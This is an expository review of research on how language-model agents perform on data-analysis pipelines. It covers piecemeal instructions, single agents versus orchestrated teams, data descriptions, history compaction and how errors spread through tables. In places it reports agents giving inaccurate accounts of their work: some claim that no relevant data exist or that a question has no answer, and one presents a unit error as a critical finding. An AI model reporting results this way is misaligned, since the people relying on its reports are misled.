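*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on dividing up a request. The researchers gave 15 models the same information either all at once or a piece at a time. They used about 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and SQL database queries, and simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

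In one database task, the full instruction asks for the names of stores that have more products than the average store. Laban and colleagues split it into four pieces, and another language model, playing the user, reveals at most one piece per message. The user first asks for large stores, then specifies that size means the number of products, then that "large" means above the average for all stores, and finally that only the names should be returned. The model under test can respond to each message in any way and is not told that more pieces will follow.

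Splitting an instruction into pieces also changes its wording, which might make it harder to understand. To test this, Laban and colleagues added a control condition in which the model receives all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. If the rewording were the problem, scores would fall here too, but they averaged 95.1 per cent of the scores with the original instruction. When the same pieces arrived one at a time, scores fell by 39 per cent on average.

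Three of the stronger models in the study show the pattern on the two tasks closest to data analysis (figures are percentages correct):

| Model | Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Python | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | SQL | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Python | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SQL | 93.9 | 81.5 | 34.9 |
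| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Python | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SQL | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |

The scoring even favoured the piecemeal condition, because a model could answer after every message and was scored on its best answer. In the other conditions it could answer only once.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per condition, which let them separate two kinds of decline. They define a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score, or how well it does in a good run, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. In piecemeal conversations, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task. The models could often still solve the problem, but their results varied much more from run to run.

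The transcripts suggest this happened because models tended to propose a complete solution before they had all the requirements, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on that attempt even when new information contradicted it. Longer replies made the problem worse because they contained more assumptions. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between.

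Splitting an instruction into two parts was enough to cause the problem. In a smaller test with 31 complicated instructions, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 points with the whole instruction to 49 points with the instruction in two parts. Splitting it further made less difference.

Lowering the temperature did not solve the problem either. When GPT-4o received everything in one message, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the gap from 18 points to 3. In piecemeal conversations the gap stayed at around 30 points, because one different word early on can change the rest of the exchange. Repeating the requirements helped somewhat more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 per cent in ordinary piecemeal conversations, 65 per cent when each message repeated everything so far, and 77 per cent when a final message restated the whole request. It scored 93 per cent with the original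 instruction.

### Results on newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, and on Python tasks some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

An independent retest also found smaller losses in a newer model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same kinds of task and scored only the final reply. When the information came in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok 4.5 scored best on complete instructions but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna, so a high score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't show that a model can handle a divided request.

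Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated different ways in which a conversation can develop. In one, the user reveals missing details. In another, the user finishes one task and moves on to a related one that reuses some of the earlier details, which is closer to what happens between the steps of a pipeline. Each conversation contained two such events. These are the results for GPT-5.5, in percentages correct:

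| Task | Everything at once | Details revealed gradually | Switch to a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 |
| SQL | 80.0 | 76.0 | 65.0 |
| Web-style search | 65.0 | 46.0 | 62.0 |
| Software repair | 86.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 |

On mathematics and SQL, GPT-5.5 lost little accuracy when it only had to collect details, but far more when it had to carry information from one task into another. Search shows the opposite pattern, so there is no general rule. With 50 to 200 questions per task, a difference of four points could be chance, but the drop from 80 to 65 on SQL is harder to explain that way. SQL accuracy recovered to 75 when each message restated the complete current request.

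The same study has a close parallel to the Gemini Flash 3 result. GPT-5.1 solved 72 per cent of the software tasks when it had all the information at once and none in conversations that combined all the types of change. Tack and colleagues found that it had used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching through files. As with the file path, the score of zero came from a shared obstacle in the set-up, so it is a poor estimate of how much harder the task itself had become.

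### When the steps are complete in themselves

The conversation studies do not confirm that a single prompt is better for data analysis, because the pieces of instruction in Laban and colleagues' study differ from steps in a pipeline. A piece such as "Size means the number of products" is useless alone, and it changes the answer to the request before it. Each of Cui and Alexander's stepwise prompts describes a whole task, and nothing in step 4 changes what step 3 should have done.

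A translation test in the longer preprint of the conversation study, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), comes closer to that situation. They gave two models a ten-sentence German document to translate into English, either whole or two sentences at a time. On a scale that measures overlap with a human translation, GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the whole document and 40.9 with two sentences at a time, while GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. Neither model scored lower when it received the document in parts, apparently because a model can translate most sentences correctly without seeing the rest.

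So dividing a job does not by itself make models less accurate. Accuracy drops when a later part depends on something the model has to piece together from earlier messages. A pipeline lies between the two cases. Its tasks are separate, like the sentences, but the data connect them, and a later script may need to know where a file is or why some of its cells are blank.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, make a similar distinction. They split a model's chance of success into two factors, roughly

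P(success) = P(it identifies the request) × P(it carries the request out)

and argue that only the first factor suffers in a long conversation. Their remedy is a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction, and it recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also claim that better training alone cannot solve the problem, since the missing information is simply not in the conversation.

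That claim doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. By the end of each conversation in Laban and colleagues' experiment, the user has revealed every piece of the request, and models do well when given the same pieces in one message. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also reports that training raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent on requests given piece by piece. The training taught the model to hold back its answer in the early turns and to answer at the end as it would have answered a complete request.

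Liu and colleagues have a point about stepwise pipelines, though. If the prompt for step 2 doesn't give the location of `step1.csv`, and the model can't see the script that saved it or look at the disk, then the information is missing. Even a better-trained model would have to guess the location, though it would guess more sensibly.

Showing the model its earlier scripts is an obvious remedy, but it carries some risk. Li and colleagues took piecemeal conversations, replaced all but the last of the model's replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, so the earlier replies had been slightly harmful overall. Removing them raised scores by 22.3 points in tasks where the model called software tools but lowered scores by 13.3 points in Python tasks, which suggests that models write better code when they can see their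 earlier code.

Cui and Alexander's design could test this by adding a condition with five separate prompts, each including the full path of its input and the script that produced that input. If Gemini Flash 3 then completed its runs, the missing information would explain the earlier failures. If it kept failing, that would strengthen the case that the problem is writing the pipeline in separate parts.

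## Does splitting the work help once a model can run its code?

Splitting the work mostly doesn't help the strongest current models. In October 2026, Sourati and colleagues reported that dividing an analysis among several agents lowered the accuracy of the three strongest models they tested by 5 percentage points on average, but raised it by 23 points for two models that often answer without looking at the data. Running the code does help with failures that produce an error message, such as the mishandled file path that stopped Gemini Flash 3, because the agent sees the message. Errors that produce no message are harder to catch, and a second agent that reviews the work often accepts them.

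### Crashes and silent errors

In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (Liu, Abulawi and colleagues, 2025), agents used about 24,600 measurements to build neural networks that predict critical heat flux, the point at which a nuclear fuel rod stops transferring heat efficiently. In one run, an evaluation script crashed because it had the wrong file path. A supervisor agent sent the script and the error log to a repair agent, which corrected the path, and the script then ran.

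The researchers ran this team and a single agent ten times each. All 20 runs finished, although seven hit at least one error. The average prediction error was almost the same, at 250.4 kilowatts per square metre for the team and 251.1 for the single agent. The team used 68 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write), which Liu and colleagues attribute to specialisation. But the team followed a fixed order of scripts the researchers had programmed, while the single agent had to work out each next step, so the saving may come from the fixed order.

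Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, planted faults in a chain of arithmetic steps that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out, with 30 runs for each type of fault. When a tool visibly failed, the agent did the calculation without it and always reached the right result. With an ambiguous instruction, it succeeded in 30 per cent of runs. It never succeeded with three other types of fault that gave no error message, such as corrupted information in the context, and retrying only reproduced the mistake. This complete failure is partly a result of the design, because a corrupted value in this chain always makes the final answer wrong.

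An agent that still has the raw data is better able to catch errors, because it can check results against that data. But nothing prompts it to do so, and a separate reviewing agent ought to make sure the check happens.

### One agent against a team

Sourati and colleagues compare a single agent with orchestration, which divides the work among four roles. A planner without tools splits the question into subtasks. Specialist agents for files, Python, SQL, and web or document search carry them out, each in its own context, and return condensed results. A verifier accepts each result or sends it back, and a finalizer writes the answer. Both setups use the same model, tools and step limits.

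The study also tests two other techniques, a semantic layer and compaction. A semantic layer is a written description of the data that gives each column's meaning, units and missing values, and the keys that join the tables. Compaction replaces the growing history of a run with a short working memory, which the model rewrites after every step. The researchers tested all eight combinations of the three techniques with seven models on 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks, including KramaBench.

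The models fall into three groups by behaviour. "Investigators" almost always inspect the data and keep going. "Premature answerers" often reply without running any code. GPT-5.5 did this on 54 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 24 per cent. "Early stoppers" inspect the data, but in about 15 per cent of runs they report that no relevant data exist, usually on tasks that at least one investigator solved. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points, with the cost per task as a multiple in brackets.

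| Group | Models | Orchestration | Semantic layer | Compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 (1.7×) | −0.4 (1.9×) | −2.0 (1.2×) |
| Premature answerers | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +22.8 (4.0×) | +3.0 (1.4×) | +0.3 (1.4×) |
| Early stoppers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 (2.3×) | +4.6 (1.1×) | −1.2 (1.8×) |

Orchestration uses far more model calls than a single agent, so its large gain might simply reflect more computing. To test this, the researchers required a single GPT-5.5 agent to run at least one action before answering and, in a second condition, to use as many calls as the team had used on the same task. Its KramaBench score rose from 22 per cent to 40 per cent in the first condition and 38 per cent in the second, while the team scored 73 per cent. The forced agent typically ran one action and then repeated an answer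 until the notices stopped. In at least half of the runs, it had already given that answer before looking at the data. The planner's requests for specific evidence made the model do work that extra calls alone did not.

GPT-5.4 gained only about a third as much as GPT-5.5, and turning on its reasoning helped it more. With reasoning on, it scored 72 per cent on KramaBench, compared with 63 per cent for its best combination of techniques without reasoning, and cost about the same as with orchestration. GPT-5.5 already reasons by default, and more reasoning effort hardly changed its habit.

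Changing the model may be better still. A single Opus 5.5 agent averaged 69 per cent across the five benchmarks at $0.60 per task, compared with 58 per cent at $1.57 for GPT-5.5 with orchestration.

### Why the strongest models lost accuracy

With orchestration, the investigators got 11.4 per cent of tasks wrong that they had solved alone, and solved 6.4 per cent that they had got wrong alone. The teams usually reached every source they needed, so missing data rarely explains the losses. The losses came mainly from tasks that chain a database with documents and web searches, where accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points. On tasks that stay within files or a single database, Sourati and colleagues found no overall loss, though GPT-6 Astra dropped 6 points on KramaBench. For a strong model analysing a folder of CSV files, a team may therefore do little harm to accuracy, but it adds cost for little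 benefit.

The verifier approved 87 per cent of the investigators' wrong answers. This figure seems to count only answers that were still wrong at the end. If so, it leaves out mistakes that the verifier caught and a specialist then fixed, so it doesn't show how often the verifier catches errors. But accuracy fell overall, so any errors it caught did not make up for the new mistakes.

One likely reason is that the specialists return condensed results. Suppose a specialist reports about 200 reappointment rates for New Brunswick, all between 0 and 1. The report would look complete whether or not the code had dropped the blank organisations, and the verifier would have to request the row count unprompted to tell the difference. A simple rule that compares row counts would not depend on the verifier making that request.

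Astra's verifier tended to err in the other direction, by being too strict. In one task, the question was whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Working alone, Astra answered correctly in four calls. With orchestration, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a measure of fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that the question had no determinable answer. On one of the five benchmarks, Astra's planner gave this kind of non-answer on 15.5 per cent of tasks.

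For the two Claude models, the share of answers that expressed uncertainty fell instead, by 35 percentage points for Opus and 29 for Sonnet. On questions that left something open, the investigators stated their assumptions in 23 per cent of runs when working alone and in 8 per cent as a team. This is a loss for data analysis, because a reader who doesn't know that the analysis excluded blank organisations can't object to that choice. The assumption may have been clear in the specialist's own work and left out when it condensed its result.

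### Describing the data and condensing the history

The semantic layer helped the models that stopped early more than orchestration did, for only about 10 per cent more money. It showed that an answer existed and which files might contain it, so these models stopped early less often.

The investigators sometimes relied on the layer instead of inspecting the data. With the layer, Opus stopped using tools in 73 runs where it had used them before, and started using them in only 11. In runs where the investigators stopped inspecting the data, accuracy fell from 68 to 31 per cent. On KramaBench's beach tasks, for example, the layer correctly stated that each datasheet has one bacteria value per row. Opus and Sonnet then read only that column, whereas without the layer they had inspected the headers and also used columns for individual sampling sites. The instructions said to check the layer's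 description, but the models treated it as complete.

In compaction, a model hands off work to itself through a working memory that holds the goal, the finished work, the computed values with their evidence, and the open questions. Compaction kept each prompt to about three times the length of the first one, compared with fourteen times when the full history was kept. In one benchmark of business data, most models kept 92 to 100 per cent of their computed values each time they rewrote the memory. But each rewrite requires another model call to generate text, and output tokens are the most expensive kind, so total costs rose even though the prompts were shorter.

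Some models also began to repeat steps. By its ninth call, GPT-5.5 had found which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms, but it then used about 300 more actions verifying the answer. On the business benchmark, 42 per cent of its runs with compaction reached 100 calls or more, compared with none of its runs without compaction. Models that stopped early tended instead to repeat steps to recover something that a rewrite had dropped.

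Compaction makes most sense when the history would otherwise no longer fit in the context window. It helped the early-stopping models most on the longest tasks, but lowered their scores by 8 points on short ones. Even when prompts exceeded 60,000 tokens per call, it halved the tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Combining compaction with orchestration worked worst, because every specialist's condensed result then passes through a memory that the model keeps rewriting.

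### Good plans that agents don't follow

A dedicated planner would be an obvious improvement if planning were the hard part of an analysis. *SANA* tests this by using idealised versions of an agent's components and varying one component at a time while the others stay ideal. The ideal planner supplies the correct sequence of subquestions, and ideal search returns only relevant files. With ideal analysis, the agent states what it wants to compute. If the request matches a step in the reference solution, the agent receives the verified answer; otherwise, a stronger model writes the code.

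Besides KramaBench, the researchers used 135 tasks from LakeQA, a benchmark in which the agent must search about 40 million datasets. The gains are in percentage points and compare each ideal component with the most basic version tested. For planning, the most basic version had no planning tool.

| Ideal component | KramaBench, GPT-5.4-nano | KramaBench, GPT-5-mini | LakeQA, GPT-5.4-nano | LakeQA, GPT-5-mini |
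|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +12.0 | +3.6 | +3.0 | +9.6 |
| Search | +2.4 | +6.0 | +14.1 | +13.3 |
| Data analysis | +24.1 | +14.5 | +8.2 | +18.5 |

Data analysis brings the largest gain in three of the four columns. The test probably overstates this gain somewhat, because the ideal tool can supply a correct intermediate answer, and on a short task the last intermediate answer may be nearly the final one. Planning brings less, partly because the agents' own plans were often already close to the ideal plan. On LakeQA, a language model judged about 80 per cent of them similar to it. But GPT-5-mini mostly or fully followed the intended sequence in only 46 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.4-nano in 24 per cent. Giving them the ideal plan raised these figures only to 57 and 28 per cent.

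A study of older open-source models seems to point the other way. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?*, conclude that planning matters more than understanding the data or writing code. They tested small models from the Qwen2.5 family on statistical questions and on tasks drawn from scientific research. Describing the tables in the prompt hardly helped. A version specialised for coding scored 36.5 per cent on the statistical questions, while the general version of the same size scored 39.7 per cent. In a sample of 354 wrong responses, most errors came from faulty reasoning, such as a wrong hypothesis or stopping too early, and a small share came from defective code.

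This is weaker evidence for planning than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues reached the conclusion largely by ruling out the alternatives. The general 7-billion-parameter model also still made coding errors, at rates of 35 and 54 per cent on the two benchmarks. They also use "planning" broadly, to include interpreting results and choosing the next operation. In *SANA*, much of that belongs to the agent's policy, meaning the decisions it makes as it works, which an ideal plan does not replace. The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Models often identify roughly which steps an analysis needs but make mistakes carrying them out, and a planner that writes a better list of steps at the start does little to prevent those mistakes.

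### Do weaker models gain more?

Sourati and colleagues found that orchestration brought larger gains where the single agent scored lower and so had more room to improve. It raised accuracy in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark in which the single agent scored 45 per cent or less, but lowered it in 13 of the 17 in which the single agent scored higher.

The paper argues that a model's gain from orchestration depends more on whether it already looks at the data than on how accurate it is. The best evidence is a comparison of two models with similar starting scores. GPT-5.5 started at 21 per cent and gained 35 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 25 per cent and gained less than one point because it was already looking at the data. The comparison is persuasive, but it covers only two models. Across all 35 combinations, the gain correlated about as strongly with starting accuracy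 (−0.65) as with the share of answers given without a tool (+0.60).

Results are similar for business software. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a pair of agents, one planning and one executing. The pair helped weaker models modestly. With Claude Opus 4.6, the single agent solved 78.7 per cent of tasks and the pair solved 78.8 per cent, but the single agent was cheaper.

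A model can also be too weak to benefit, because it has to write the specialists' instructions and combine their results. In a medical setting, *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) reports that small models often failed to create useful specialists. Ministral-3-14B did worse with several agents in all six comparisons, whereas gpt-oss-20b did better in five of six. In *SANA*, the ideal plan helped the weaker model more on KramaBench but the stronger model more on LakeQA, so the benefit doesn't depend simply on model strength. The models most likely to benefit are those that can coordinate other agents but don't investigate properly on their own.

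### Splitting the work so that a person can check it

A person may want to see an analysis in parts even if the model doesn't need it. Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, tested this with three tools built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model far behind the current ones:

- The conversational tool solved the whole task at once, and the user could ask for changes in further messages.
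- The stepwise tool worked on one subgoal at a time. It showed its assumptions, let the user edit them, and then wrote and ran the code for that step.
- The phasewise tool covered the whole task in three phases, with editable assumptions about the columns, then an editable plan, then the code.

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each of the three tools. The researchers chose and altered the six tasks so that the model failed every time without help. For example, a question about Korean dramas with only one genre required the user to notice that some genres were labelled "Unknown" and that a few vote counts were far out of range. Participants knew that their job was to find the model's mistakes.

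Participants finished 101 of the 108 tasks within 15 minutes, but with up to two hints from the experimenter. They declared a task finished while errors remained 31 times: 13 with the conversational tool, 10 with the phasewise tool and 8 with the stepwise tool. Neither this difference nor the difference in completion time was statistically significant. With 36 attempts per tool, though, the study could easily miss a moderate benefit, so it doesn't establish whether splitting the work helps people find errors.

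The participants' impressions of the tools differed more clearly. They felt more in control with the stepwise and phasewise tools and found it easier to check and correct the results. Some liked having only a few lines to review at a time. But people also felt overwhelmed by information in the phasewise tool, and some users of the stepwise tool disliked not knowing what came next. Changing an early step could also erase the user's edits to later steps.

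Splitting the work may not fully explain the better ratings. Both new tools let people edit the code directly and ask side questions about the data, while the conversational tool allowed neither. A fairer comparison would have added those features to the conversational tool. The study also shows that feeling in control is a poor guide to accuracy, because even these alert and experienced users accepted a flawed result in more than a quarter of the tasks.

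### When a split is worth making

The length of the job matters as well as the model. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, treat splitting as a trade between two costs. A single agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up. A fresh agent starts with a short context, but the handoff may lose something. In their illustrative example of an agent reconciling a ledger, the chance of getting every step right is

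P(success) = exp(−(sum of step losses + 0.02 × number of handoffs))

where each step's loss is 0.002 + 0.000005 × the number of tokens in the context. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each step adds 400, and each handoff summary takes 300.

With these numbers, a single agent gets all five steps right 94 per cent of the time, while five agents doing one step each succeed 88 per cent of the time. But splitting the work helps over fifty steps, where ten agents doing five steps each succeed 41 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a single agent.

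Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for one model on a ledger task and predicted that five-step agents would do better once the job exceeded about 10 steps. They did at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but the researchers tested nothing shorter than 20. Splitting suits a ledger task because the steps are alike and a short summary can carry most of what matters. In a pipeline like the New Brunswick one, the steps differ and the reasons for earlier choices matter more, so a handoff may do more harm.

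For an analysis of files that takes about five steps, the evidence favours one strong agent with access to all the data. Splitting makes more sense for long jobs made of similar steps, or when the best available model doesn't inspect the data even with its reasoning on. A split designed by someone who knows the task may also work where an automatic one doesn't. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment in which an expert's division of a task with a very long context raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automated multi-agent systems failed on the same task.

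A person can check the steps without using several agents. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that a tool could first attempt the whole task and then let the user inspect and change it in detail. One agent could do the New Brunswick analysis in a single run and still save `step1.csv` through `step4.csv` for someone to open.

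## How does a wrong intermediate table change the final result?

The same wrong table can leave one result unchanged and reverse another, depending on the operations that follow the mistake and the question being analysed. In the small example below, losing one of four groups turns a regression slope from +0.036 to −0.042, while losing a different group doesn't change the slope at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made both harmless and harmful mistakes when it analysed a real eye-disease dataset. In seven runs it wrongly left out 184 eyes, which hardly affected the main estimates. Less visible mistakes in how it built the statistical model caused the serious damage.

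### The pipeline as a chain of functions

Each step of a pipeline is a function that takes one or more tables and returns another. For the New Brunswick pipeline, let D be the yearly files and T₁ to T₄ the outputs of the first four steps:

T₁ = f₁(D), T₂ = f₂(T₁), T₃ = f₃(T₂), T₄ = f₄(T₃)

The regression result is therefore f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(D)))). If step 2 delivers a wrong table T₂* and the later steps work correctly, the inherited error in the regression is

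f₄(f₃(T₂*)) − f₄(f₃(T₂))

This difference can be zero even when the two tables differ. Software engineers call this failed error propagation. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) defines it as a case where a faulty statement puts the program into a wrong state, but its output matches the corrected program's. In a single chain, where each step reads only the previous step's output, an error that has disappeared doesn't affect later steps. But step 5 also reads T₃ directly, so a mistake in T₃ that leaves the slope unchanged will still misplace a point on the chart.

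Operations hide errors by discarding information. Clark and Hierons, whose work *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) summarises, measure this with a quantity they call squeeziness:

squeeziness of f = H(input) − H(output)

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value. Suppose a slope could take eight equally likely values, four of them positive. Recording the slope takes 3 bits and recording only its sign takes 1, so a step that keeps only the sign loses 2 bits and has a squeeziness of 2. If a mistake replaces the correct slope with one of the other seven at random, the sign is still correct three times in seven. Clark and Hierons found that squeeziness correlates strongly with how often faults are hidden. But squeeziness is an average over possible inputs, so an analyst can't use it to determine whether a particular mistake will show in the result.

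### A worked example

Suppose step 2 has correctly marked 24 appointments from a single year. They fall into four groups, and the organisation's name is missing for the largest. Step 3 should produce this table:

| Organisation | Appointments | Reappointments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| (missing) | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |

Step 4 then fits a line through the four points. With x for the number of appointments and y for the rate, the slope is

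slope = Σ (x − mean x) × y / Σ (x − mean x)²

The mean of x is 6, so the four groups lie −4, −2, 0 and +6 away from it. The top of the fraction is

(−4 × 0.50) + (−2 × 0.25) + (0 × 0.33) + (6 × 0.75) = 2

and the bottom is 16 + 4 + 0 + 36 = 56. The slope is 2/56, or +0.036, which means that each additional appointment goes with a predicted rate 3.6 percentage points higher.

Now suppose the script uses the default group-by in pandas, which drops rows with a missing key. Only A, B and C remain. The mean of x falls to 4, the top of the fraction becomes −0.33 and the bottom becomes 8. The slope is therefore −0.042, so larger organisations now appear to reappoint people less often.

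A merge can cause a different kind of error by duplicating rows. Suppose the script keeps the missing name but adds each organisation's budget between steps 2 and 3, and the budget table lists B twice. The merge then duplicates each of B's four appointments, so B has eight appointments and two reappointments. B's rate is still 0.25, but its point moves right on the chart, and the slope falls to +0.022.

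If the same merge happened before step 2, that step would count the second copy of each record as a repeat, so B would have five reappointments out of eight and the slope would be +0.030. The table below adds two more cases and shows the overall reappointment rate alongside the slope.

| What goes wrong | Slope | Overall reappointment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.036 | 54% |
| Missing name dropped | −0.042 | 33% |
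| B duplicated after step 2 | +0.022 | 50% |
| B duplicated before step 2 | +0.030 | 61% |
| C lost | +0.036 | 61% |
| Missing name dropped and B duplicated after step 2 | −0.042 | 31% |

No step crashes in any of these cases, and every column has a valid name, type and range. Duplicating B after step 2 cuts the slope by more than a third but lowers the overall rate only from 54 to 50 per cent. Losing C raises the overall rate to 61 per cent but leaves the slope unchanged. Checking only the slope would therefore reveal the duplicated rows but not the lost group.

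The missing group matters so much because it lies far from the others. Statisticians measure a point's influence of this kind by its leverage:

leverage = 1/n + (x − mean x)² / Σ (x − mean x)²

where n is the number of points. The highest possible value is 1. The missing group's leverage is 0.89, so the line has to pass close to it. C lies exactly at the mean and has the lowest possible leverage, 0.25. Losing it removes a quarter of all appointments but changes only the height of the line.

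Dropping blanks probably has a smaller effect in the real New Brunswick data. About 56 records lack an organisation, or roughly five a year if spread evenly, while the average group has about 18 appointments. Still, Cui and Alexander list the handling of missing names among the data-preparation differences that made their slopes vary, and some of those slopes differed in sign.

The last row of the table contains two mistakes but has the same slope as with one. Its three remaining points happen to lie exactly on a line, so the standard error of the slope is zero and the result looks conclusive, even though the slope has the wrong sign. None of the other slopes in the table, including the correct one, is statistically significant, because there are so few points.

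### Which operations enlarge an error and which dilute it

Research on privacy offers a more general way to follow a wrong row through a pipeline. Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to published statistics, and the right amount of noise depends on how far one person's record could change the answer. Johnson, Near and Song (2017), in *Towards Practical Differential Privacy for SQL Queries*, work this out for common database operations. They call an operation T "c-stable" if, for any two databases x and y that differ in one row,

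d(T(x), T(y)) ≤ c

where d counts the rows that differ. An analyst can read x as the correct table and y as the same table with one wrong row. The constant c is then the largest number of wrong rows that can come out.

| Operation | Possible effect of one wrong row |
|---|---|
| Filter rows or select columns | One wrong row |
| Merge | As many wrong rows as there are matches for the key in the other table |
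| Count by group | Two wrong counts, if the row ends up in the wrong group |
| Sum | An error as large as the column's range of values |
| Average | An error that shrinks as the number of rows grows |

Errors grow mainly through merges, and several merges in a row multiply the effect. Johnson and colleagues describe a query that counts triangles in a network by merging a table of links with itself twice. The most connected point appears in 65 rows. One changed row can alter up to 131 rows after the first merge and up to 8,711 after the second. These are worst cases, and the true number is usually lower. But merges are common. Among 8.1 million queries that Uber employees wrote, 62 per cent contained at least one.

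The bounds are a limited guide to generated pipelines because they cover only a single wrong row, while one faulty line of code can affect a whole group. They also don't cover regression, which can undo the way averaging dilutes an error.

In the four-group example, if step 2 wrongly marks one more of B's four appointments as a reappointment, B's rate rises by 25 percentage points. The same mistake in the group of twelve raises that group's rate by only 8 points, because the rate averages over more appointments. But the larger group is three times as far from the mean of x, so each point of error in its rate changes the slope three times as much, and either mistake changes the slope by 0.009.

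The two mistakes change the slope in opposite directions because B is to the left of the mean and the larger group is to the right. If step 2 makes both mistakes, their effects cancel and the slope is again exactly +0.036. An evaluator who compared only slopes would mark this pipeline as correct, although two of the four rates in its table are wrong.

### A wrong divisor in a weather comparison

Errors can also cancel when they multiply every number by the same factor. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case among 800 runs in which agents carried out research projects from first idea to written report. An agent using the model Qwen3.7-max compared Aurora, an AI weather model, with HRES, a conventional forecasting system. The main result was supposed to be Aurora's typical error in predicting, five days ahead, the height at which air pressure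 falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard test of weather models.

The agent used the root-mean-square error, which squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. Grid cells cover less area near the poles, so each latitude has its own weight. For 727 points in time, 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes, the correct formula is

RMSE = √[ Σ (weight × error²) / (sum of latitude weights × 727 × 240) ]

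The agent's code took the last number from the wrong dimension of the data and divided by 121 instead of 240. This made the average squared error 1.98 times too large and its square root 1.41 times too large, so the agent reported an error of 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9.

The same factor inflated the errors of both forecasting systems, so it dropped out of every comparison between them:

(1.41 × Aurora's error) / (1.41 × HRES's error) = Aurora's error / HRES's error

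The percentage differences, the count of wins for each system and a correlation measure that doesn't depend on scale were all correct, so the agent's conclusion that Aurora did better held up. The agent found nothing suspicious when it reviewed its own work. But a reader who compared the 37.9 metres with a published figure for another model would have been badly misled.

The mistake began when an earlier version of the code crashed because the array of weights didn't match the shape of the data. The agent corrected the numerator of the formula but not the denominator. The code then ran without an error message, but the calculation was still wrong, so being able to run code and respond to error messages didn't prevent the mistake here.

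An error cancels out of a ratio only when it changes both parts by the same factor. In another run that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent simulated the amount of free zinc in healthy and cancerous cells. The agent cited a normal range of 10 to 100 picomolar (a unit of concentration) in its report, but its simulated healthy cells had 0.46 picomolar. It compared the cancerous cells with this baseline and reported increases of 640 and 1,300 times. With a baseline in the normal range, the larger increase would have been between 6 and 60 times.

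A wrong factor can also push a number across a threshold. A third agent studied whether a voltage measurement can reveal different kinds of wear in a battery. A unit error made the signal from one kind of wear ten times too weak. The agent calculated that this wear would have to reach 122 per cent to be detectable, which is impossible, and presented this as a critical finding that contradicted the original paper. Without the unit error, the limit would have been about 12 per cent. The contradiction could have prompted the agent to check its units, but the agent attributed it to a property of the battery.

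### An eye-disease study analysed again

Fei and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and each involves one main mistake. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, followed several mistakes through repeated runs of the same clinical analysis. They used a published study of neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. The study covers 7,802 eyes and 118,255 visits to Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its researchers had released their data and code, so Wu and colleagues could compare each run with a known result.

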